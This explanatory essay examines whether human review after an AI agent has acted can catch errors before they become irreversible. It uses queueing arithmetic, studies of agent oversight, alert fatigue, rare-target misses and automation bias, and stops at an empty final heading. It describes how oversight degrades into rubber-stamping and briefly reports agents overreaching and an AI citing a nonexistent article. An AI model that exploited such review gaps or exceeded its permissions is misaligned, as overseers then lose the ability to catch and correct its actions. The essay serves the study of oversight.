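# Whether human review after the fact keeps pace with autonomous action

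## What after-the-fact review is and what it has to do in time

In after-the-fact review, a person inspects an action that an automated system has already carried out. Banks and online platforms rely on it, and companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, send messages or move money. The system is allowed to act at once because someone is expected to check later and undo whatever was wrong. This protects people only if the check happens, is a real inspection, and comes while the action can still be undone.

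Suppose an agent that handles customer service for a shop issues a refund at 02:00, and the shop can recall the payment until noon. Those ten hours are the *reversal window*, the time after an action during which someone can still undo it with acceptable effort and expense. The refund enters an employee's review queue at 02:00. She starts reading the night's log at 09:00 and decides on the refund at 09:10. The *review latency*, the time from an item's entry into a review queue to the reviewer's decision on it, is seven hours and ten minutes. *Detection latency* is the time from an error until someone or something recognises it as an error. If the employee sees at 09:10 that the money went to the wrong customer, the detection latency is also seven hours and ten minutes. If she approves the refund and an accountant finds the mistake in March, the review latency is unchanged, but the detection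 latency is months. The shop can no longer recall the payment by then, so it is left with *remediation*, which means finding and repairing the harm from wrong decisions, often in bulk and long afterwards.

A ten-hour window is generous. The payment processor Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds "for a short period of time", according to its guide *Refund and cancel payments*. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes the window as very short. The guide's only figure is 30 minutes from creation, and it appears in a passage about the company's test environment. If live refunds have a similar limit, the 02:00 refund becomes final at 02:30, six and a half hours before anyone reads the log. A person must also cancel card refunds by hand, because Stripe accepts their cancellation only through its web dashboard and not through a merchant's own software.

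### Before, during or after the action

The shop could instead use the employee for approval beforehand, where the agent proposes a refund and waits for a yes, or for live monitoring, where the employee watches the agent work and can stop it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, combines the two by asking for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requiring the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

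In practice people mix these arrangements. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers discussed review afterwards most, but they also set limits on the agent and drafted plans with it beforehand. They rarely watched an agent in real time, perhaps because they had cut the work into small tasks that finished quickly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners and found that live involvement was common. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69.2% said they step in while the agent works, 52.3% check the result once it has finished, 50.5% set limits in advance and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Both studies rely on self-reports, and 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked for one company, so it is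 hard to say how much people watch agents live.

The simplest reason to review actions afterwards is that the system doesn't have to wait. If approval were required first, the customer would have to wait until 09:00 for the refund proposed at 02:00. Even when someone is available to approve actions, the interruptions add up. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that approval defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), step-by-step approval also becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps.

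People also find it difficult to judge a proposal. One reason, given in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), is that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, since a step that looks harmless alone may complete a sequence the user would have refused. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, depending on their group. The highest figure comes from the group whose own standing rules had already decided which actions reached a prompt, so the groups did not judge the same mix of actions.

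### The argument for judging results

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues for reviewing a language model's actions after they run. At the time, people mostly verified a model's output, such as a piece of code or a proposed action, before letting it run. The paper calls this "pre-facto validation" and objects that code is notoriously hard to understand by reading. Under "post-facto validation", the model acts first and the person judges the result. In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant with access to their email to write to their boss, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient instead. A person who sees the sent email can easily spot the mistake, but it has already gone out, so the proposal depends on two safeguards, which the team built into an open-source program.

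One safeguard is the ability to undo what the agent does. When the agent calls an outside service such as Slack, the program looks in a stored table for the call that reverses it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and the program records whether the reversal worked. The program's designers concede that this guarantees nothing and accept that the model may be wrong "at most once". Developers who need certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know to be reversible. For databases, users choose between two settings. Under the first, the agent's change takes effect, and undoing it relies on a reversing operation that the model writes and the program first tests on a miniature copy of the database. Under the second, the database holds the change open until a person commits it or rolls it back. Only the second guarantees an undo, but other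 users may have to wait for the decision, which takes away part of the appeal of later review.

The other safeguard, damage confinement, is for actions that nobody can reverse. It limits the worst possible damage by restricting what the agent can access. For example, an assistant may read email but not send it, or a request that mentions Slack may unlock the Slack credentials but not the bank's. Patil and colleagues describe damage confinement as a measure of the user's risk tolerance. Someone might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still deny the agent access to their bank account.

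*POLAR* (2026) traces the idea of compensating for a completed step to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. In that pattern, each step of a long job is paired with another that compensates for it if the job later fails. SagaLLM (2025) and STRATUS (2026) brought the pattern to AI agents; STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a dedicated "undo agent" to revert. In both systems, the rollback starts when software registers a failure or a worsening score. Both follow the undo half of the 2024 proposal, but neither includes the person who looks at the result and decides whether to undo it.

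Whether a result is easier to judge than a proposal depends on the work. Patil and colleagues say it is better to taste a cake than to assess its recipe, but that for an audit report, checking the process may be preferable. They call their preference for judging results partly philosophical, and they report no trial with human reviewers. Later studies with people give the claim mixed support. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found finished code hard to review because they had not written it; one compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to reread the whole result in case the fix had changed other parts. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to verify because people can run and test it, and that in other fields verifying a result may take the same expertise as producing it.

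In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised agents on multi-step tasks, checking the work either only at the end or also at chosen points along the way. With the intermediate checks, participants finished 13.54% faster on average, and 81% of them preferred having these checks. When people checked only at the end, an early mistake had already spoiled the later steps, so they had to find the first wrong step and have the agent redo everything after it. The study did not compare intermediate checks with approving every step beforehand, so it doesn't support requiring such approval. It does suggest that a result is easiest to judge and repair before the system has built much on it.

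### From the action to the undo

A review can protect someone only if the system records the action, a person then gets to the record and recognises the error, and the undo finishes before the reversal window closes.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, which would tell them what an agent did. To reverse an action, they would also need the earlier state, or at least an identifier for finding the payment or file, and the system has to save this when it acts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works expose any rollback mechanism. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, are rarer still. The count covers research papers, and commercial products may do better.

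Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full.
- Whoever is to restore it already has the authority to do so, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. In the shop, the employee may spot the wrong refund at 09:10 and then spend the morning looking for a manager authorized to cancel it. Waghmare and Sufi suggest "act, then notify" only for actions that meet all three conditions. For an action that someone can only compensate for, at a known cost, they would have the agent ask first or stay within a pre-approved budget.

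The third condition is the only one that technical care cannot satisfy after the event. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from the state of the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) puts it, reverting a file does not retract a release, so an organisation has to judge an undo by its consequences, not by whether the command ran. Some actions cannot be reversed at all, though Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled.

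Delay also makes undoing an agent's action riskier. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a set of test files, added a later edit to a different paragraph as if by a colleague, and then tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but when both edits touched the same line, it stopped without resolving the conflict. An undo that is safe at 02:05 may therefore destroy a morning's legitimate work at 11:00, so the time for safe reversal can run out while the undo command still works.

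Because each step works only on what the step before it let through, the shares multiply. Take 100 wrong refunds, all of them in the log. If reviewers reach half of them in time, recognise the error in 0.6 of those they reach, and successfully undo 0.9 of those they recognise, they repair

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

or 27 refunds. The other 73 stand, although no single step did worse than a half. If the log had missed one wrong refund in ten, the result would fall to about 24. The product also indicates where effort pays. A perfect undo would raise the repaired share only from 27% to 30%, while reaching every wrong refund in time, with the other shares unchanged, would raise it to 54%.

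The 0.5 in this calculation is a share of the wrong refunds, but organisations can more easily count a share of all actions. *Coverage* is the share of all actions that a person inspects at any time, and the *in-time review rate* is the share that a person inspects before the reversal window closes. If reviewers take refunds in random order, the in-time review rate is also a fair estimate of the share of errors they reach in time. With good *triage*, which means deciding which items to review first, later or not at all, reviewers can reach most errors while inspecting a minority of actions. Bad triage can lead them to miss most errors even when they inspect most actions.

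### Three meanings of keeping pace

When managers say review is keeping pace, they usually mean that the *backlog*, the items awaiting a decision, is not growing. Over any long period, this requires *utilisation* to be below one. Utilisation is the rate at which items arrive for review divided by the rate at which reviewers can handle them. Keeping pace can also mean that reviewers decide before the deadline, or that they inspect items well enough to catch errors.

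The shop can meet the first of these standards and fail the others. Suppose the agent issues 150 refunds a night, all recallable until noon, and the employee reads 25 an hour from 09:00. She could read 200 in an eight-hour day, so utilisation is 0.75. She finishes at 15:00, so coverage is 100% and the backlog is zero every evening. But by noon she has read only 75, so her in-time review rate is 50%, and any mistaken refunds she finds in the afternoon can no longer be recalled.

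She could meet the deadline by reading twice as fast, at 72 seconds a refund instead of 144, which would raise the in-time review rate to 100%. But if hurrying halved the share of errors she recognises, from 0.6 to 0.3, the shop would repair 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of its wrong refunds, the same as before. In the extreme case, hurrying becomes *rubber-stamping*, signing off an item without an inspection that could have changed the decision. Software warnings do not necessarily help. If most of the refunds a program flags are *false positives*, items wrongly flagged as problems, the employee may develop *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention to warnings after many have proved unimportant.

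The queue's records show the backlog and, if someone has noted when each window closes, the in-time review rate. They do not show the share of errors that reviewers recognise, because an error that a reviewer passed looks the same in the log as a correct refund. To estimate that share, the shop needs errors it knows about from elsewhere, such as customers' complaints, a second, slower reading of a sample, or wrong refunds it planted in the queue.

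## How a review queue behaves as volume approaches and passes capacity

A team can review everything only if the work fits into the time its reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose the shop's employee now reads refunds as they come in during the day and takes two minutes over each. If 27 refunds arrive in an hour, they need 54 of her 60 minutes, so the condition holds, with a utilisation of 0.9. At 31 an hour they would need 62 minutes, and the backlog would grow.

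L is easy to underestimate because it includes more than reading time. Naito also counts the time a reviewer spends classifying the item and acting on the decision. If one refund in ten is wrong, and each wrong one takes another 12 minutes to cancel and explain to the customer, the average rises from 2 minutes to 3.2. The employee's capacity then falls from 30 refunds an hour to about 19. A fault that produces many wrong refunds therefore reduces capacity when the shop needs it most. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a refund takes two minutes on average, whether or not it is wrong, and the shop has one hour to recall it.

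### Why meeting the condition on average is not enough

At 27 refunds an hour, the employee has six spare minutes in each hour, but she cannot save them up. If no refunds arrive for ten minutes, she sits idle. If eight then arrive together, she finishes the last of them 16 minutes later. A queue forms even though she can handle the average volume.

The simplest model of this has one reviewer, who takes items in the order they arrive. The University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) defines its two kinds of randomness. Arrivals follow a Poisson process, which means that the number arriving in any stretch of time does not depend on what came before. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ the number that arrive, the chance that an item takes longer than D hours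 from arrival to decision is

exp(−(μ − λ) × D)

The formula follows from the number of items an arriving refund finds ahead of it. At a utilisation of 0.9, the chance of finding exactly n others in the system is 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. The refund must wait for those n reviews and then for its own. Adding up exponential review times over this random number of items gives another exponential distribution, with an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a capacity of 30 an hour and a one-hour window, the results are:

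| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time to decision | Share decided too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.80 | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 28 | 0.93 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 29 | 0.97 | 60 minutes | 37% |

When arrivals rise 7%, from 27 to 29 an hour, the share of reviews that are late rises more than sevenfold. The employee's working day hardly changes. At both volumes she is busy nearly all the time, and her average capacity exceeds the average load.

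The length of the window matters as much as the spare capacity, because the formula multiplies the two. To keep the late share at 1%, their product has to be about 4.6. With a ten-hour window, the employee needs spare capacity of less than half an item an hour. With a one-hour window she needs 4.6, so she can take on about 25 refunds an hour. With a ten-minute window she needs nearly 28, so she could take on only two or three refunds an hour and would spend more than nine-tenths of her time waiting for work. Few employers would pay for that, so when the window is very short, a person is unlikely to review every item in time.

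### Bursts, shifts and teams

Real queues can do better or worse than this model predicts. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait for a review to start at 27 arrivals an hour would fall from 18 minutes to 9, according to a formula in *Queueing Problems with Solutions* that covers any pattern of review times. The late shares are also long-run figures. Close to capacity, a queue takes days of continuous work to reach its typical length, so an employee who started each morning with an empty queue would have a late share below 37%.

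Bursts make delays worse. Suppose the agent issues 60 refunds at once after a product recall and does nothing else that day. The employee decides 30 of them within the hour and the other 30 too late, even though her utilisation over the day is only 0.25.

The timing of reviewers' shifts can do even more damage. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives an extreme example in which posts arrive only early in a period and reviewers work only late in it, with a gap between them as long as a post stays relevant. The reviewers have enough total capacity to review every post but reach none in time. The shop has the same problem with the refunds its agent issues at night, and utilisation averaged over a whole day doesn't show it.

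Reviewers do much better sharing one queue than working separately. If ten employees each keep their own queue of 27 refunds an hour, a decision takes 20 minutes on average and 5% are late, as in the table. If all ten draw from one queue of 270 an hour, the average falls to a little over three minutes, because a refund waits only when all ten are busy. *Queueing Problems with Solutions* shows a related result for computers, that replacing one large machine with n small ones, each with 1/n of the capacity and traffic, makes average times n times as long. A team of n reviewers gains somewhat less than a factor of n from sharing a queue, because each review still takes one person two minutes.

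A pooled team therefore needs a smaller reserve in proportion to its size. The ten employees could accept 297 refunds an hour against a capacity of 300 and still be late with only about 5% of them. Their reserve is three refunds an hour, the same as for one employee who accepts 27 an hour, but it is 1% of capacity instead of 10%. But if one of the ten is ill, capacity falls to 270 and the team is overloaded.

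### When arrivals exceed capacity

Suppose 60 refunds an hour now reach the single employee, who can still handle 30. The backlog grows by 30 an hour. A refund that arrives t hours after the start finds about 30t others ahead of it, so it waits about t hours. The employee reaches the refunds from the first hour before they become final, but none of the later ones. From the start of the third hour, every refund she opens is already final.

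Over an eight-hour day, 480 refunds arrive. She reads 240 of them, so coverage is 50%, but only the 60 that arrived in the first hour are read in time, so the in-time review rate is 12.5%. If the overload continues, that rate falls towards zero while she still decides 30 refunds an hour, so a manager who measured only her output would not see the problem.

A short overload also causes delays long after it ends. If arrivals drop back to 27 an hour after that day, the backlog of 240 shrinks by only three an hour. New refunds remain late until fewer than 30 are waiting, which takes about 70 working hours, or nearly nine days. Utilisation from new work is only 0.9 during that time, but the employee still misses almost every window because she is reviewing refunds that are already too late to recall.

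### Which item to take next

The employee can decide at most about 30 refunds an hour, whatever order she takes them in, unless she picks the quick ones. When 60 arrive each hour, she can therefore decide at most about half in time. If she takes the oldest first, she decides almost none in time. The simplest alternative is to take the newest first. She then decides half the refunds, on average about four minutes after they arrive, and never reaches the rest because newer ones keep coming in.

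Below capacity, the better review order depends on the volume. Virtamo's *The M/M/∗/ queue* shows that the average time in the system is the same whether the server takes the oldest customer first, takes the newest first or divides its effort among all of them, but that the spread of times differs. At 29 arrivals an hour, the average is 60 minutes under either order. Oldest first spreads the delay widely, so 37% of refunds miss the window, while newest first concentrates it on a few refunds that wait for many hours, so only about 9% miss it. At 27 an hour, where long backlogs are rarer, newest first does slightly worse than oldest first.

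The employee can also take the oldest first but drop whatever has expired. D. Y. Barrer analysed queues of this kind in 1957, with customers who leave if nobody has begun to serve them within a fixed time. Applied to the shop, with the same random arrivals and review times as before, the rules compare as follows:

| Share of refunds not decided within the hour | 27 arrivals an hour | 29 arrivals an hour | 60 arrivals an hour |
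|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 5% | 37% | all, after the first hour |
| Newest first | 6% | 9% | 50% |
| Oldest first, dropping expired refunds | 1% | 4% | 75% |
| Oldest first, dropping refunds with under ten minutes left | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Dropping expired refunds helps so much at 29 an hour because the time the employee spends on them makes the next ones late. Under heavy overload the same rule works badly, because she is always opening refunds with only a minute or two left, and half of those reviews finish after the window has closed. Dropping refunds with ten minutes left recovers nearly all of that loss, but she still reaches a typical refund about 50 minutes after the agent issued it. Reviewing the newest refunds first saves the same number and leaves most of the hour for finding an authorised manager or resolving a conflict with later work.

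Windows of different lengths call for another rule. Suppose 30 bank transfers are waiting, all recallable until the evening, when a card refund arrives with 30 minutes left. If the employee reviews items in order of arrival, she reaches the refund an hour later and cannot recall it. Under *earliest deadline first*, she reviews it next, and each transfer waits two minutes longer. If any order would let her decide everything now waiting in time, earliest deadline first will too, because moving a more urgent item ahead of its neighbour in such an order never makes either one late. When all windows are equally long, the oldest item always has the earliest deadline, so the rule is the same as first come, first served. Under overload it then fails in the same way, unless the employee drops items whose deadlines she can no longer meet.

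None of these rules depends on which refunds are likely to be wrong. Suppose a risk score places 80% of the wrong refunds in the riskier half. If the employee reads only that half, she can reach up to 80% of the errors in time with an in-time review rate of 50%. With the same shares as before for recognising and undoing errors, the shop would repair 43% of its wrong refunds instead of 27%. She can't quite achieve this by reading the riskier half in order of arrival, because 30 refunds an hour would leave her no spare capacity. She would have to raise the risk cutoff slightly, so that about 27 refunds an hour qualify. The score must also depend on the time left, since there is no reason to hurry for a risky refund that has already expired.

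If reviewers choose refunds by risk score and never open the low-scoring ones, nobody learns whether the scores are right. A new kind of error that receives low scores can then continue indefinitely, and the harm builds up slowly.

### Backlogs that stay short because items expire

The Erlang-A model, used for call centres, describes queues in which customers may give up waiting (the A stands for abandonment). Each customer's patience, the longest they will wait, varies at random with a known average. When customers arrive faster than they can be served, the queue grows until they give up as fast as the excess arrives, and then it stays roughly constant. If 60 refunds arrive an hour, the employee handles 30 and the average patience is one hour, the queue settles at about 30 refunds.

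Unlike a caller who hangs up, an expired refund stays in the queue until someone removes it. Every refund also has the same one-hour window, so when the employee takes the oldest first, each refund waits nearly the full hour before she opens it or it expires. If the shop removes expired refunds automatically, the backlog therefore levels off near 60 and looks healthy, even though half of the refunds become final unread. If the shop leaves them in, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, which makes the problem visible, but the employee wastes time on refunds she can no longer recall. The shop can avoid both problems by moving expired refunds to a separate list and counting them there.

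### Working faster at the cost of quality

So far the employee has always taken two minutes on average. But a person facing a growing queue is likely to speed up, which lowers L, and the capacity condition then formally holds again. Anand, Paç and Veeraraghavan modelled this trade-off in 2011 and called it the quality-speed conundrum. In their model, customers value a service more the longer the provider spends on each of them, but they also dislike waiting, so the provider has to choose a speed that balances the two.

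The same reasoning applies to review. Suppose the employee recognises 60% of errors at 30 refunds an hour and 30% at 60 an hour, with the share falling steadily in between. With 27 arrivals an hour, the share of errors she recognises in time is the share she recognises multiplied by the share she reaches within the window. At 28 reviews an hour this is 39%, because she works carefully but is often late. At 31 it peaks at 58%. At 60 she is never late but recognises only 30%. When the queue is close to capacity, a small increase in speed greatly raises the share of errors she recognises in time, but beyond 31 reviews an hour each further increase lowers it.

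When overloaded, the reviewer catches the most errors by working faster than her old pace but not so fast that she reads everything. With 60 arrivals an hour and 30 careful reviews, she sees half of the errors and recognises 60% of those, so she catches 30% of the total. If she reads all 60, she sees every error but recognises only 30%. At 45 reviews an hour, she would see three-quarters of the errors and recognise 45% of those, or about 34% of the total, provided she spends no time on expired refunds. These percentages assume that her recognition rate falls in a straight line as her pace rises. A reviewer whose judgement collapsed beyond a certain speed would have a different best pace.

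Some evidence from real work suggests that less time means worse review. Naito cites a study of patent examiners in which promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. Fatigue, which the simple formulas leave out, may lower quality further even at a constant speed.

### Deciding what to send to the queue

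A system can decide which items should enter the queue instead of sorting one that is already too long. Lykouris and Weng study this problem for a platform that moderates posts. Software provisionally keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to send it to a human reviewer. Until a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, a harmful post that was kept continues to do harm, and a harmless post that was removed stays unavailable. Each post also has a limited lifetime, after which nobody looks at it and a correction has no value.

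Lykouris and Weng start from a case with the same ratio as the overloaded shop. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods. Ideally, the reviewer would check half the posts immediately and the software would handle the rest, which would avoid half of the expected harm. If the platform sends no posts to the reviewer, it avoids none. If it sends all of them, the queue grows steadily, and Lykouris and Weng prove that over a long enough run at least two-thirds of the harm remains, compared with half in the ideal case.

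According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically send a post to a reviewer when its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. Because the thresholds don't change with the length of the queue, this rule sends too many posts on busy days and too few on quiet ones. It may also send the wrong posts. Posts in one category may average close to the borderline but be so alike that a review rarely changes anything. A reviewer may be more useful in a category that looks clearly harmless on average but contains a few very harmful posts, which the reviewer would catch.

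Their own rule compares the benefit of a review with the delay that it causes to others. The system sends a post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period of relying on the software, ℓ is the post's lifetime, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight. For a single type of post with a lifetime of 400 periods, they would set β to 1/20. If r is 0.5, the left side is 10, so the system sends new posts while ten or fewer are waiting and otherwise leaves them to the software. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes its oldest post.

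Because the length of the queue determines how many posts are admitted, the queue cannot grow without limit. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average loss compared with the ideal grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime. If the platform sends either every post to review or none, the loss can grow in proportion to the lifetime itself. They also simulated 500,000 periods in which staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. Their rule stayed close to the ideal for all the lifetimes they tested, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted intake to the current arrival rate and staffing, but this was not enough without also accounting for the number of posts waiting.

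The software also learns from reviewers' decisions. Lykouris and Weng construct a case with text posts, half of which are harmful, and videos, which have much shorter lifetimes and are harmful 95% of the time. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers never get to a video. The software therefore has no examples to learn from and keeps every video on the platform. The remedy is to reserve one place in the queue for a type of post on which the software's predictions are still uncertain, and to have reviewers take that post first. The same method would address the blind spot in reviewing refunds by risk.

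The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. It also assumes that the platform knows each post's lifetime in advance and that a post does the same harm in every period of that lifetime, although many posts get most of their views early. Lykouris and Weng name all three as open problems, and they tested the rule in simulations, not on a working platform.

### The capacity condition applied to AI output

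Two papers from 2026 apply the condition to work produced with AI, and both argue from a model without collecting field data. Naito considers patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. He mainly argues that if the load rises by a constant percentage each year while an institution adds a constant number of reviewers, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial reserve. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays this by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the remaining time.

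Together with the waiting-time formula, this implies that a queue with short windows can become overloaded with little warning. At 30% annual growth, utilisation rises from 0.9 to 1 in about five months. In that time, the single employee with a one-hour window goes from 5% of reviews being late to a backlog that never stops growing.

Naito also proposes capping reviewers' hours. This protects them from overload, but he shows that it does not limit the backlog. If the work entering the queue exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows without bound, so the institution must also limit what enters. He describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. In his simulation, institutions that only add reviewers run out of capacity after a median of five years, but he chose the simulation's ranges himself. One of them is a 10% to 40% annual increase in reviewing time per item, for which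 he says there is no direct evidence.

Naito's subject, patent examination, also differs from after-the-fact review in two ways. A patent application has no effect until an examiner decides on it, so overload at a patent office causes delay, whereas wrong refunds stand when a shop's review queue is overloaded. A patent office also cannot easily control how many applications arrive, while a company that runs an agent can often control its volume by slowing the agent down. Naito excludes settings where an institution has that control.

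*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers software teams in which AI agents write code, automated checks test it, and a person must approve each change before release. As long as the agents produce decisions no faster than the reviewer can understand them, the reviewer can answer for the changes they approve. As the agents' output grows beyond that rate, the reviewer has less time for each decision. Past some multiple of the reviewer's capacity, Romanchuk and Bondar argue, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer sees that the automated checks have passed and signs. They add that more automated checks can make this worse, since a reviewer with no extra time will look at the test results instead of the code.

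The throughput gap restates the capacity condition, but the conclusion needs stronger assumptions. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a person must approve every change individually and that the organisation values speed above careful checking. Without the first assumption, a reviewer facing twice as many changes as she can handle could inspect half of them properly and let the rest through unread, as the shop's employee does when she drops expired refunds. Without the second, changes would wait for review. They also hold that understanding fails abruptly at the threshold instead of declining gradually, but they do not measure where the threshold lies. They say their argument does not need this measurement, and they describe their examples as schematic.

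The claim applies only to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as releasing software or making a payment, and excludes reversible actions. A refund issued by an agent is reversible until the window closes. Before then, the shop loses only time if the review is late. Afterwards, an employee's signature on the refund has no effect, whether or not the employee has read it.

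## Whether reviewers still inspect what they sign off

Even when the employee reaches a refund in time, her signature protects the shop only if she has inspected the refund. The calculations so far assumed that she recognises 60% of the wrong refunds she reads at her normal pace. Rushing lowers that share, and so do habits that a reviewer can develop even with plenty of time.

### Too many warnings

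Researchers have studied these habits in hospitals, where software constantly gives clinicians things to check. Some systems warn doctors about problems such as allergies when they prescribe a drug, and the doctors can accept or override the warning. Others notify clinicians of test results. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011), a primary care provider said they got 60 to 70 alerts a day and needed two to three minutes for each. That adds up to between 2 and 3.5 hours a day, and the provider said there was "no time allowed for alerts". Some colleagues came in at weekends to catch up.

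Providers in the same focus groups also complained about alerts they had no need to see. When most warnings are false positives, dismissing them can become a habit. Clinicians may then overlook the warnings that could prevent harm, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), which reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

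Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, when clinicians have too much work or must work too hard to tell useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, when they see the same alert again and again. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites figures from earlier research that suggest both matter. Clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by 10% when the number of repeated alerts rose by 5%. If the 30% decline compounds, a clinician who accepts 30 of every 100 alerts that arrive alone accepts only about ten of every 100 when a visit has four. More time for each visit might relieve the overload but would do little about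 desensitisation.

A high override rate does not show that clinicians are ignoring good warnings. If 95 of 100 alerts are useless, a clinician who overrides only those 95 has judged every alert correctly. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review both how often clinicians overrode alerts and whether those overrides were appropriate.

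Asking staff whether they are tired of alerts does not reliably show whether they still check them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue because the system's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A hospital that surveyed only fatigue could miss alerts its staff had given up on.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

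Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and skin lesions. Experts show the effect too. A news report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but 12% when the same cancers appeared in a set of images where cancer was common.

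The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund reviewer who is good at spotting duplicate payments might still miss a kind of mistake that comes up once a year. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments tested people searching images, not reading payment records.

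Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three ways the rarity of targets can cause misses: people may stop searching sooner, they may demand more evidence before calling something a target, or their eyes may be drawn less to things that resemble one. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses are only mistakes in the response, made because observers get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly.

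At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, reviewers of 1,000 items would miss 35 errors if the agent made 500, and three if it made ten. The more accurate agent still lets fewer errors through, but reviewers catch only 70% of its errors, compared with 93% for the less accurate one. This becomes dangerous if an organisation gives a more accurate agent more freedom, for example to issue larger refunds, and expects reviewers to catch the same share of errors as before.

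Making people search more carefully has proved difficult. Becker and colleagues list failed attempts that included forcing a delay before each answer, showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at, and filming them. Filming improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a system suggests even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking them. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information needed to notice the mistake.

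Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects the same of people who repeatedly approve agents' actions. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said they begin well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. This is an experienced engineer's opinion, without measurements to support it.

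Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake or they were short of time, which can be a sensible form of triage. Others realised only when something went wrong that they hadn't checked carefully. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another described checking the AI's work at first, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing a good job. A good record justifies expecting fewer errors, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the outputs that are wrong.

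### An experiment with a coding agent

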